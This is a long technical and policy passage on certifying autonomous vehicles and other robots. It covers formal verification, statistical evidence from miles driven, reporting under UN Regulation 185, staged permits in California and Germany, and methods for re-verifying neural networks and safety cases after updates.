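In the 2022 paper's worked example, a drone and a wheeled robot deliver parcels in the same neighbourhood. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands where it is and stays there until it reconnects. The paper defines a crash as the grounded drone and the robot occupying the same place.

Two numbers describe the connection:

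- p1 is the probability that the flying drone loses it in a given step;
- p2 is the probability that the grounded drone regains it in a given step.

The requirement is

¬Crash U Goal

where U means "until". There must be no crash until the drone reaches its goal, and the drone must actually get there, so one that never leaves the depot fails.

Bakirtzis and colleagues model the neighbourhood as a Markov decision process, in which a system in a given state chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Street intersections are squares on a grid, and the robot moves at random because the drone's designer doesn't control it. The model is parametric, meaning that it leaves some probabilities open, here p1 and p2. For given values of p1 and p2, the model checker Storm finds the best policy, a rule for choosing the drone's actions, and calculates how likely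 that policy is to meet the requirement.

At first, the designer knows neither number and assumes they are equal. On that assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time, whatever the shared value is.

A simpler calculation shows how such a floor can arise. Suppose the drone has to cross ten squares and loses its connection at most once in each. While it is on the ground, the robot reaches it with probability r in each step, and if the robot doesn't come, the drone reconnects with probability p2. The chance of a crash in each square is then

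p1 × r/(r + (1 − r)p2)

If p1 and p2 are equal, this is never more than r. With r at 1 per cent, the drone crosses all ten squares at least 0.99¹⁰ (about 90 per cent) of the time. Frequent losses do little harm because the drone also recovers quickly.

It is strange to assume that p1 and p2 are equal, though, because a weak signal ought to make losses more frequent and recovery slower. In the ten-square version, a p1 of 0.5 with a p2 of 0.05 cuts the success rate to about 42 per cent. The paper presents equality as a first guess. If transitional or confirmatory tests show that the values differ, the designer goes back to the early phase and repeats the analysis with two parameters.

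The analysis can also produce a condition for approval. Bakirtzis and colleagues give an illustrative limit of p1 ≤ 0.15, which the drone might meet in a suburb but not among concrete buildings that block the signal. The manufacturer could then fit a better radio, or somebody could put up more signal towers. But a limit on p1 alone does not ensure a high success rate, because success also depends on recovery, p2. With p1 at 0.15, the ten-square drone succeeds 97 per cent of the time if p2 is 0.5, and 77 per cent if it is 0.05.

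In a city with suitable flat roofs, the best policy succeeds for every value of p1 and p2. The drone flies from roof to roof, crosses a gap only when it can do so without risk, and otherwise waits where the robot can't reach it. The waits may be extremely long, so the designer might have to add the battery's charge to the model.

All these results come from a grid model, not drone flights. Bakirtzis and colleagues point out that a machine that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. The grid is therefore useful for rejecting designs, but a design that succeeds there may still fail outdoors.

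The model is useful to a regulator mainly because it shows what to measure. Connection losses are common enough to count in an afternoon. If the drone completes 19 independent steps without a loss, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that p1 is below 0.15, because 0.85¹⁹ is less than 0.05.

### What operating data can show

Deaths are much harder to measure. If a car causes λ deaths per mile on average, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

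e^(−λn)

which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the upper 95 per cent bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to American roads in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. They took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To rule out a higher rate, a fleet needs

3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

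without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. And reaching it would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver.

Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in their rate. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles driven up to June and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but so large a difference over that many miles is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

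An average over the whole fleet is weak evidence about safety in any one context. If 5 per cent of the fleet's 270 million miles were on freeways, that would be 13.5 million freeway miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would only rule out a freeway death rate above 22 per 100 million miles, which is twenty times the rate for human drivers. A regulator who approves each use for a specific context needs the miles broken down by use and context.

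Updates make the problem worse. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month, no version accumulates more than 20 million miles. The current version's miles alone can give a bound no better than 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting every version's miles gives a much lower bound, but some of those miles were driven by software that no longer runs. The miles Waymo's cars drove before the August 2025 release gave no evidence of how that release's new predictions would affect the cars near a stopped school bus.

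Whether miles remain valid evidence after an update depends on what they are evidence for. Miles that show how often pedestrians step out late, or how slippery a street gets, are evidence about E and mostly remain valid, though they may not if the new version drives more timidly and pedestrians learn to take advantage of it. Miles that show how well the detector works are evidence about M, and they lose much of their value when the manufacturer retrains the detector. If a proof covers every version in the permitted set C, the manufacturer can keep using the old miles to support the proof's assumptions about the environment and collect new ones for the detector.

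Whatever rule the regulator adopts for miles driven before an update should also apply to crashes before it. Otherwise a manufacturer can release an update after each death and start counting again. A fleet whose true death rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing the required distance without a death, so in 14 attempts it is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

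Regulators can also count near misses, which are far more frequent than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to the UN group that works on automated driving, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The researchers used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and tested how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832. The score is the probability that a measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive, so guessing would score 0.5.

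That is good enough to follow trends but not to judge single events. Suppose a threshold flags 80 per cent of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20 per cent of those that don't. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one warning in 25,000 precedes a crash. A driverless car may also crash for reasons that the measures miss. For example, it can keep a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead while failing to detect a pedestrian.

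### Reporting under UN Regulation 185

The new UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems makes this kind of evidence part of the approval. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted it expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles continuously, report on their performance and equip them to record safety-relevant data. The companion Global Technical Regulation follows the same approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft requires manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. Manufacturers must provide the recorded data in a standard format, with enough explanation for others to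 interpret it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the result as a regulatory feedback loop.

The draft distinguishes "critical" from "significant" occurrences and provides for periodic reports. The reporting thresholds are contentious. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and technology companies in the United States, objects that injuries needing "medical attention" could include those treated with a bandage bought at a pharmacy. It also doubts the value of reporting every vehicle that needs a tow, because minor damage to a sensor can immobilise a driverless car. The alliance would prefer the thresholds that American companies already use to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

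Its examples are fair, and a regulator that receives too many trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But thresholds that depend on damage or injury leave out events that end harmlessly by luck. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE identified another gap, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. When a car can't continue, it should reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. The text required a report if the car failed to do so, but not if it stopped in an unsafe place, such as across a tram line, or got in other vehicles' way while stopping. In October the United Kingdom was still raising questions about reporting after such stops, and the European Commission was proposing amendments to the reporting rules.

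*In use monitoring of AVs*, a British proposal from the transport research organisation TRL, instead has the manufacturer tell the regulator immediately if an event shows that the safety case is no longer valid. Most other data would go into periodic reports, which the regulator would search for trends. This suits formal verification well. If the example car's brakes achieved only 3 m/s² on a dry road where the proof assumes 5, the manufacturer would have to report it even if nobody got hurt.

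Much of this is still largely unimplemented. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) described the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. The UN rules also will not apply automatically everywhere. The United States takes part in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process to adopt all, part or none of the regulation.

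Reporting also creates legal risk for companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that safety cases, occurrence reports and recorded data would together form an extensive record for use in American civil courts, and it wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions. Engineers may write less candidly about what went wrong if their analyses have no protection, but too much protection may leave an injured pedestrian unable to prove a claim. A regulator could protect the manufacturer's analysis while leaving the raw recordings available to the court.

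### Tracing an event to its cause

A report helps keep the proof and the rule compatible only if someone works out which part of the argument failed. The claim M, E ⊨ S narrows the search. If the proof is correct and the car still violated S, either the car did something M excludes or the surroundings did something E excludes. If the car satisfied S and the outcome was still illegal or dangerous, the problem is in S or in the law.

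| What the recordings show | Cause | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The car did something that M excludes | System fault | Repair the car, or correct M and repeat the proof |
| The surroundings broke an assumption in E | False assumption | Restrict where the car drives, or prove the claim with a weaker assumption |
| The car satisfied S but broke the law | Missing requirement | Add the requirement to S |
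| The car obeyed the law and still created a danger | Poor rule | Ask the rule-maker to amend it |

Waymo's freeway service in 2026 shows how hard this can be in practice. On 11 November, five months after the recall over closed construction zones, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. It says nobody was injured and no vehicles collided.

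The construction closure fits at least three rows of the table. The detector may have missed the cones, which would be a system fault. The software may have relied on a map or data feed that still showed the lane as open, which would be a false assumption. Or the software may have recognised the cones as obstacles to steer around but had no requirement to treat a row of them as a closed road. Investigators can tell these cases apart if the car recorded what it detected and which map it used, as well as where it drove.

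The patrol car case may involve a different problem, a missing requirement. A car that drives around a police roadblock would satisfy a specification that lets it pass stationary vehicles when there is room. But if the specification covered roadblocks and the software mistook the patrol cars for ordinary traffic, the fault would resemble the one with the school buses. The rule itself could also be at fault if it was written for a human driver who understands an officer's gestures.

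Choosing the wrong row leads to the wrong repair. An engineer who treats a missing requirement as a detector fault will retrain the detector, and the next version will detect the roadblock more reliably but still drive around it. When a similar event follows a recall, investigators should therefore ask whether the earlier repair addressed too narrow a cause. Some repairs also take time. By 30 November, according to Carscoops, Waymo had issued two further safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. Until a fix exists, the available remedy is to remove the affected context from the list.

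These freeway events would not have changed the 82 per cent figure even if it had covered November, because the analysis behind it covers only injury crashes and no one was hurt when the cars entered a closed road. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break a particular rule that human drivers rarely break.

Tracing a cause may become harder as designs change. Some companies use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan told the UN group that such systems are difficult to analyse after an accident and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Investigators could still establish that the car violated S while E held, and so that M was wrong. But they might not be able to say which part of the model to repair, or whether retraining had removed the fault or only made it rarer.

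### Staged permits in California and Germany

California has approved autonomous vehicles in stages for years, without using a formal model. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

California can quickly return a company to an earlier stage of approval. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but let it continue testing with a safety driver. In the terms of dynamic certification,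 Cruise went from confirmatory back to transitional testing. Waymo's freeway ban in 2026 was narrower because it removed only one context.

Germany divides the decision differently. Under a 2021 law, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will operate. An operator expanding to another town can keep its vehicle approval but needs permission for the new area. This is closer to a list of contexts. The local authority may also know about a blind junction or a school entrance that a federal engineer would miss.

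California's stages depend mainly on how much supervision the car has, while Germany's approvals depend more on where it drives. California's scheme makes it easy to put a human back in the car after a failure. Germany's makes it clearer which surroundings somebody has examined, though many local authorities will know little about automated driving. A regulator could combine the two by setting a level of supervision for each area.

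Neither scheme specifies what evidence would permit the next expansion. Bakirtzis and colleagues want that link, so that a measured p1 below 0.15, for example, would permit operation in the suburbs. Without it, a company can't predict what it must show to expand, and the public can't check whether the company has shown it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, asks for practical guidance on changing the operational design domain without full recertification for each small adjustment. The regulator could address both concerns by publishing, at the first approval, the next few contexts and the measurements and proofs each one requires.

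### Who bears the risk of learning

The strongest ethical objection to staged approval is that it makes people part of an experiment without their consent. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part and can leave, whereas a pedestrian who lives on a test route has not agreed and may not know about the trial. The passengers and the company get most of the early benefit, while part of the risk falls on people who will never use the service.

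Bakirtzis and colleagues call "deploy and monitor" a "recipe for repeated failures and harmful incidents". They want engineers to discover as much as possible through models, simulators and controlled sites before the machine is used around the public. They also want the people affected to help decide what counts as acceptable behaviour.

Supporters of earlier deployment reply that waiting also leads to deaths. If driverless cars really cause 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, each year of delay results in injuries that could have been avoided. This argument is persuasive for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. It is weak for a new fleet, whose cars may be better or worse than human drivers, and for an established fleet entering a new context, where its old average may not apply.

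A regulator can try to limit the harm that each stage could do. After n miles without a serious crash, the bound on the rate is 3/n. If the regulator wants the next stage to cause no more than 0.1 serious crashes on average, even at that worst-case rate, it can allow N further miles, where

N × 3/n ≤ 0.1

so N is at most n/30. Each stage then adds about 3 per cent to the fleet's experience, and a tenfold increase takes 70 stages. Few companies would accept that. A regulator who allows faster growth is either tolerating more possible harm or relying on other evidence that the true rate is well below 3/n. A proof that the car stops in time, together with measured braking and detection rates, can be such evidence, and this is perhaps the best practical reason to combine formal verification with staged approval.

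Other safeguards reduce the damage when something goes wrong. A low speed limit makes collisions less severe, and a small fleet exposes fewer people to a faulty update. Safety drivers also help, but less than one might hope. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. People are poor at supervising a machine when they almost never have to intervene, so regulators should rely less on safety drivers as the car improves.

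The regulator can also set the conditions for suspension before a stage begins, so that nobody has to negotiate them after a crash, when the company has thousands of customers waiting. The company can carry insurance that pays injured bystanders without a long dispute over fault. People on the test route also need to see the results. That need conflicts with the interests of manufacturers, whose trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wants confidentiality agreements for everyone who handles sensitive submissions, with redacted public versions where appropriate. Design details can reasonably stay secret, but it is much harder to justify keeping people who never agreed to the trial from seeing the number of miles driven in each neighbourhood, the crashes and near misses there, and the reasons for each widening of the permit.

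## Re-verifying a system after a change

When a manufacturer repairs a fault in the software, the repaired version has no proof yet. Verifying the whole system again after each repair or monthly retraining could take days. Much of the old evidence usually still holds, but engineers need a reliable way to tell which parts. They need this even when an update requires no new legal approval, because the manufacturer still has to know that the update is safe.

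### From a change to an updated safety case

The work has five steps:

1. Record exactly what changed, including weights, settings, hardware, operating conditions and tool versions.
2. Find every claim and assumption that depends on it.
3. Keep the evidence that still applies.
4. Redo the rest.
5. Update the safety case.

For the last step, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires timestamps on the evidence and automated links to earlier versions, so that an assessor can see which version each result applies to.

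The second step largely determines how much work remains. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give it a precise form. If a property held before the change, the engineer assigns one of three labels afterwards:

- "reuse" if the property still holds;
- "revise" if it no longer holds;
- "recheck" if nobody can tell yet.

The labels apply to single pieces of evidence, to the arguments that connect them, and to the whole safety case. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a claim that an alarm always leads to a safe state. It rests on three smaller claims: the formula expresses the requirement correctly, the model checker found no violation, and the checker would have found any violation that existed. A software update puts only the second claim in doubt. A new rule would affect the first, and a bug in the model checker would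 affect the third.

An argument can fail even when all its evidence is sound. Suppose a manufacturer has proved that its car stops in time on dry roads and on wet roads, and concludes that the car stops in time wherever it is permitted to drive. If the regulator then permits driving on snow, both proofs are still correct, so an engineer who checked only the proofs would not notice that they no longer cover all the permitted roads.

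Manufacturers also sell variants of the same system. Ten optional features allow up to 1,024 versions of a car, too many to write a separate safety case for each. Murphy and colleagues build one safety case for the whole family and mark which variants each part applies to. An update to an optional sensor then requires rechecking claims only for the cars that have it. Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a family of medical devices.

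Engineers still do most of this by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a literature review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, which found that safety-case maintenance was largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that impact analyses tended to be too pessimistic. An overly optimistic analysis is more dangerous than a pessimistic one, which wastes time. For example, before Waymo's school-bus recall, an engineer who looked only at claims about prediction would have labelled the school-bus claims "reuse".

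### Contracts between components

Engineers can limit how much they must re-verify after a change by writing a contract for each component. The contract states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. At 5 m/s, the example car can have a total reaction delay of 1 second and still stop within 7.5 metres. The contracts might allow the detector 0.6 seconds of that and the braking controller 0.4. The braking proof depends on the contracts, so it holds for any detector that meets the detector contract. If retraining slows the detector from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, engineers check the retrained detector against its contract and don't need to redo the braking proof.

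A replacement component may assume less than the contract allows and guarantee more than it requires, but not the reverse. A new detector that responds faster, in 0.2 seconds, but works only in daylight breaks a contract that covers night driving.

Fixed shares can also rule out safe combinations. A detector that takes 0.7 seconds breaks its contract, even though it would be safe with a controller that takes 0.2 seconds, for a total of 0.9. Engineers can move 0.1 seconds from the controller's share to the detector's and check both components against the new limits. The shares still add up to 1 second, so the stopping-distance proof holds.

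Contracts cover only the behaviour they specify. An updated prediction component could meet every limit on speed and accuracy and still change which stopped cars the planner treats as obstacles. Contracts also require clear boundaries between a system's components. Farrell and colleagues describe modularity as central to verifying the debris-grasping robot arm. A car that uses a single network for everything from camera images to steering has few internal boundaries where a contract could apply.

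### Reusing the steps of an old proof

An update to an ordinary program often affects a small part of the code, but retraining a neural network usually changes weights in many layers at once. Engineers therefore can't verify only the part that changed, though they may be able to reuse the way the verifier solved the problem last time.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of cases a verifier produces when it branches on neurons. After a small update to the network, mostly the same cases still work, so IVAN starts from the old tree and skips the attempts that failed before. In the paper's worked example, verifying the updated network takes nine bound calculations from scratch, five when IVAN reuses the tree, and three when it also removes splits that had helped little.

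IVAN always recalculates the bounds for the new network, so a poor starting tree wastes time but does not produce a false proof. In the best result, IVAN cut a verification from 76 seconds to under 2. On easy problems it was slightly slower than verifying from scratch, because storing and reusing the tree takes time.

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random to see when IVAN would break down. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was faster on all five image classifiers. It was slower on one with changes of 5 per cent, and on four with changes of 10 per cent. Typical compression or fine-tuning alters a network less than even the 2 per cent test did, but a manufacturer that retrains a detector from scratch on new data may change it far more.

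*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves contradictions instead of the tree. For example, a verifier might find that the old network cannot violate the property while two particular neurons are both inactive. If a quick check shows the same for the new network, the verifier can skip every case in which both are inactive. The method worked better on networks whose weights had been rounded than on those with connections removed. In three of the tests with removed connections, it was much slower than verifying from scratch.

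Sometimes the network stays the same but the requirement or the range of inputs changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) sets out conditions under which a verifier can then safely reuse contradictions from earlier runs. Reuse is easy when the input range narrows, because a contradiction that holds over a whole range also holds over any part of it. If a regulator raises a speed limit, old contradictions may not hold at the new speeds.

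### Proving that two versions differ by little

Differential verification proves that the old and new networks give nearly the same output for every permitted input, rather than proving the original property again. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x) in the old network and max(0, 2.1x) in the new one, with x between −1 and 1. Analysing the two separately shows that the old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.1, which only establishes that they differ by at most 2.1. Analysing them together shows that 2x and 2.1x differ by 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1 in size. Replacing negative values with zero can't widen that gap, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

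The tool repeats this calculation layer by layer. *NeuroDiff* (2020) describes an early version, which takes two networks, a range of inputs and a permitted difference. *SimCert* (2026) explains that separate analysis of the two networks gives loose results because worst-case errors accumulate from one layer to the next. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), the tool's method gives tighter bounds, provided that the networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

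Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tested their tool VeryDiff on 306 questions about collision-avoidance networks from which earlier researchers had removed 5 to 30 per cent of the neurons. VeryDiff proved that the networks stayed within the permitted difference of 0.05 in 150 cases and found counterexamples in 153. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN settled 271. For a digit classifier with 5 per cent of its 200 hidden neurons removed, VeryDiff settled 414 of 701 questions and α,β-CROWN settled 285.

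The published speed-ups look impressive, but each has a different baseline:

| Source | Networks | Change | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and colleagues | Image classifiers, 512 to 9,508 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 times (mean) | Same method from scratch |
| Ugare and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 3.8 times (mean) | Same method from scratch |
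| Li and Li | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | Weights rounded | 14.1 times (mean) | Their own basic solver |
| Li and Li | Digit classifiers, 20 to 200 neurons | 20 per cent of connections removed | 9.2 times (mean) | Their own basic solver |
| Teuber and colleagues | ACAS Xu, about 300 neurons | 5 to 30 per cent of neurons removed | 15.4 times (median) | α,β-CROWN on one processor core |

Li and Li chose a simple solver so that they could measure the effect of reuse alone, and they acknowledge that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. A method that is 14 times faster than a slow solver may still be slower than a good verifier that starts from scratch. Teuber and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN without the graphics processor it normally uses. All these networks are far smaller than a car's camera system, and most of the changes were compression, so the results provide little evidence about monthly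 retraining on new data.

Similar outputs don't guarantee the same decision. Suppose the old network gives an image a score of 5.02 for "pedestrian" and 5.00 for "signpost", and the new one gives 4.99 and 5.03. Each score moved by only 0.03, but the network now labels the image a signpost. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences did not help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class.

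They propose requiring agreement only where the old network is confident. If it assigns a class a probability of at least 90 per cent, that class's score leads every other by at least

ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2

The new network must then choose the same class if every score changes by less than 1.1. This guarantee doesn't cover images that the old network classified with low confidence, such as one of a person half hidden by a van. Where the guarantee does apply, the new network also repeats the old network's mistakes.

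A repair needs different treatment because it is meant to change some of the system's outputs. If the old detector missed people in wheelchairs, a proof that the new one gives nearly the same output for those images would show that the repair had failed. Engineers can verify the repaired behaviour directly and use differential verification to check that the repair changed little else.

### How much change a margin allows

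A bound on the difference is most useful when the old proof established a margin. Suppose a network sets the car's braking and must command at least 5 m/s² whenever somebody is on the crossing. Full verification shows that version 0 always commands at least 5.8 m/s² in that situation, a margin of 0.8 m/s².

Version 1 differs from version 0 by at most 0.3 for every permitted input. It therefore commands at least 5.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and nobody has to verify the property again. Version 2 differs from version 1 by up to 0.6. The most that engineers can now guarantee is

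5.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 4.9

which is below 5, so they can no longer clear the update this way.

Version 2 may still be safe, because the second update may have raised the commands or undone part of the first. Engineers can compare it directly with version 0. If the two versions differ by at most 0.4, version 2 commands at least 5.4 and passes. Otherwise, engineers have to verify the property again for version 2, and if it holds, the margin they find becomes the new starting point.

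Shifts of 0.3 and 0.6 are each smaller than the original margin of 0.8, but together they could lower the braking command by 0.9. As with small increases in the car's reaction delay, engineers have to measure the drift from the last verified version, here version 0, either directly or by adding up every shift since then.

Margins shrink faster when the property compares two outputs. If "pedestrian" must score higher than "signpost", an update can lower the first score and raise the second. If each score shifts by up to 0.3, the margin can shrink by up to 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same doubling when it uses a simplified network to draw conclusions about the original.

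For some updates, engineers can calculate the permitted change in advance. If only the weights of the final layer change, the resulting shift in a single output is at most the size of the weight change multiplied by the size of the largest signal entering that layer. Ugare and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how far the weights can move before the old tree of cases might stop working. With a margin of 0.8 and signals no larger than 40, the limit is

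0.8/40 = 0.02

Here "size" means the square root of the sum of the squares. A manufacturer could write this limit into the definition of C, the set of permitted versions, and check each update to the final layer with a simple subtraction.

### Regenerating a safety case for a nuclear inspection robot

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework for continuous assurance, which means keeping a safety case valid from design through operation and later updates. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility in a fixed order and measures radiation at each. The robot starts in Patrol mode. If radiation exceeds a first threshold, it enters Caution mode and slows down. If radiation exceeds a second threshold, it enters Emergency Retrieval mode, halts and waits for somebody to recover it.

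The researchers modelled the robot in two ways. They used RoboChart, a language for describing robot software as connected state machines, to specify what the controllers must do. For instance, each radiation reading must lead to the right speed command, and the robot must ignore its operator's movement commands in the two restricted modes. A model checker called FDR4 checks whether such requirements hold in every reachable state. The researchers also modelled the whole mission in PRISM, which calculates its risks from figures such as a 1 per cent probability of entering a forbidden zone on each move.

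Suppose a navigation update raises that figure to 2 per cent. For a robot that attempts all four moves, the probability of entering a forbidden zone rises from

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent

to about 7.8 per cent. When an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, the plugin runs PRISM again and rebuilds the safety argument, with one claim for each property and the formula and result attached. But the 1 per cent figure is in a separate model file. As the paper describes the plugin, an engineer who changes only the model has to save the property file again, or the safety case keeps the old result. This property also asks only for a number and sets no limit, so a person has to decide whether 7.8 per cent is acceptable.

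Regeneration also doesn't correct a badly written formula. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

which requires the robot, with probability 1, eventually to encounter warning-level radiation while in Caution mode. A robot that meets no such radiation on its route fails this requirement even if its controller is perfect. An automatically generated claim would still carry the formula, so somebody has to compare it with the written requirement.

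The framework also covers what should happen after approval. Engineers label claims to show, for example, which monitor checks an assumption and how much effort replacing the evidence would take. If the monitor detects a violation, or confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim is open again. After an update, an impact analysis would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then prioritize the invalid and uncertain claims by cost and importance to safety, and choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review for each.

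Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time phase, leaving the monitors and the automated impact analysis for future work. Engineers still have to link RoboChart results to the safety case by hand, and they add the labels manually after the plugin has generated the argument. The case study shows that software can keep part of a safety case consistent with PRISM's output, but it doesn't measure how much time this saves or how many outdated claims it catches.

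### Verifying configurations while the system runs

Some machines have to change before an engineer can help. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) present ENTRUST, a method in which the machine verifies possible new configurations while it operates. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors.

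In one scenario, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slows from four measurements a second to one. The controller considers seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each, or 147 configurations. PRISM calculates whether each one meets the two requirements, and the controller picks the lowest-cost configuration that meets both. It switches to sensors 1 and 2 and raises the speed to 3.2 m/s.

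If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it must stop the vehicle. Before deployment, engineers use the model checker UPPAAL to prove that the controller always meets this requirement and never gets stuck. They also prepare a partial safety case, with gaps for results that depend on conditions at sea. After each reconfiguration, ENTRUST fills the gaps with the new PRISM results and stores that version for later inspection.

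ENTRUST is faster than Abeywickrama and colleagues' process because it needs no engineer after deployment, but it handles a narrower range of changes. It chooses from configurations its designers have already modelled, and it assumes that the underlying vehicle and the requirements are correct. For example, it could switch between two approved detectors, but it has no procedure for verifying a newly retrained one. The time limit also has to suit the machine. At 5 m/s, the vehicle travels up to 10 metres in 2 seconds and mainly loses some measurements. A car at 20 m/s would travel 40 metres in that time, so it would need a safe backup to take over while the controller searched.

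### Stale evidence and full re-verification

Evidence that no longer applies often looks the same as evidence that does. The clearest sign of a problem is a mismatch in the records, such as a proof whose cryptographic fingerprint belongs to earlier software, or a claim older than the last change to something it depends on. A monitor may also report that the brakes or the road no longer match the proof's assumptions. Sometimes the verifier's output shows that few of the old contradictions still hold. In about a sixth of the results Li and Li report for networks with removed connections, no more than a fifth did. A manufacturer that saw a share that low after a supposedly minor update would have good reason to look more closely.

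Whether to try reuse first is partly a matter of arithmetic. If full verification takes F hours, and an attempt at reuse takes a hours and succeeds with probability p, trying reuse first saves time on average when

a < pF

If a full verification takes 10 hours and an attempt to reuse the earlier one takes 2, attempting reuse saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. It probably would after rounding the weights, but perhaps not after a change of architecture.

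For small networks, reusing earlier results may not save enough time to be worth the effort. α,β-CROWN takes no more than 116 seconds on each of the competition's 186 ACAS Xu problems, so a complete run takes at most about six hours. A manufacturer can do that overnight and avoid the risk that an engineer overlooked a dependency. Reuse is more valuable when a complete run takes weeks or a repair is urgent.

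Full verification is the safer choice when updates have used up the margin, when a change affects many components, or when somebody finds a bug in the tool behind the original proof. IVAN recalculates every bound, so a repaired version of the tool can correct the old error. But a differential proof added to a faulty original proof has the same fault, however carefully engineers measured the difference. Differential proofs are also inadequate when the law changes, because proving that the new version behaves like the old one can show only that it complies with the old rule.

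## Revising the rule and its formal specification together

When the law itself changes, somebody has to find the formulas the amendment affects, rewrite them, and work out which proofs no longer apply and which machines need attention. Regulators can make this much easier by how they draft rules and introduce changes.

### Stable duties and adjustable values

Lawmakers can put a duty in the main text of a law and the numbers in an annex that an agency may amend. The EU does this through delegated acts, which let the European Commission change non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) examines how eight EU laws on digital technology provide for their own revision. Under the AI Act, for instance, the Commission can amend annexes, but only the legislature can change the definition of an AI system.

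This suits formal verification, because a number in an annex can be a parameter in a theorem. Suppose an annex to the crossing rule sets the deceleration that manufacturers may assume every road allows, and the agency may choose any value from 3 to 5 m/s². At 3 m/s², the example car, with its half-second delay, stops from 5 m/s within

2.5 + 25/(2 × 3) ≈ 6.7 m

which is less than the 8 metres available. The manufacturer can prove the claim once for the whole range, and no later change within that range affects it. A version with a 1-second delay stops within 7.5 metres at 5 m/s² but needs 9.2 metres at 3 m/s². Its manufacturer can calculate in advance that the proof will fail once the annex value drops below about 4.2 m/s².

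The legislature has to decide early which parts of a law are essential, and it gives up some control over the rest. The method also fails when the necessary change involves more than adjusting a number. For example, Britain told drivers to give way to people waiting at a junction, and changing a stopping distance could not have expressed that duty.

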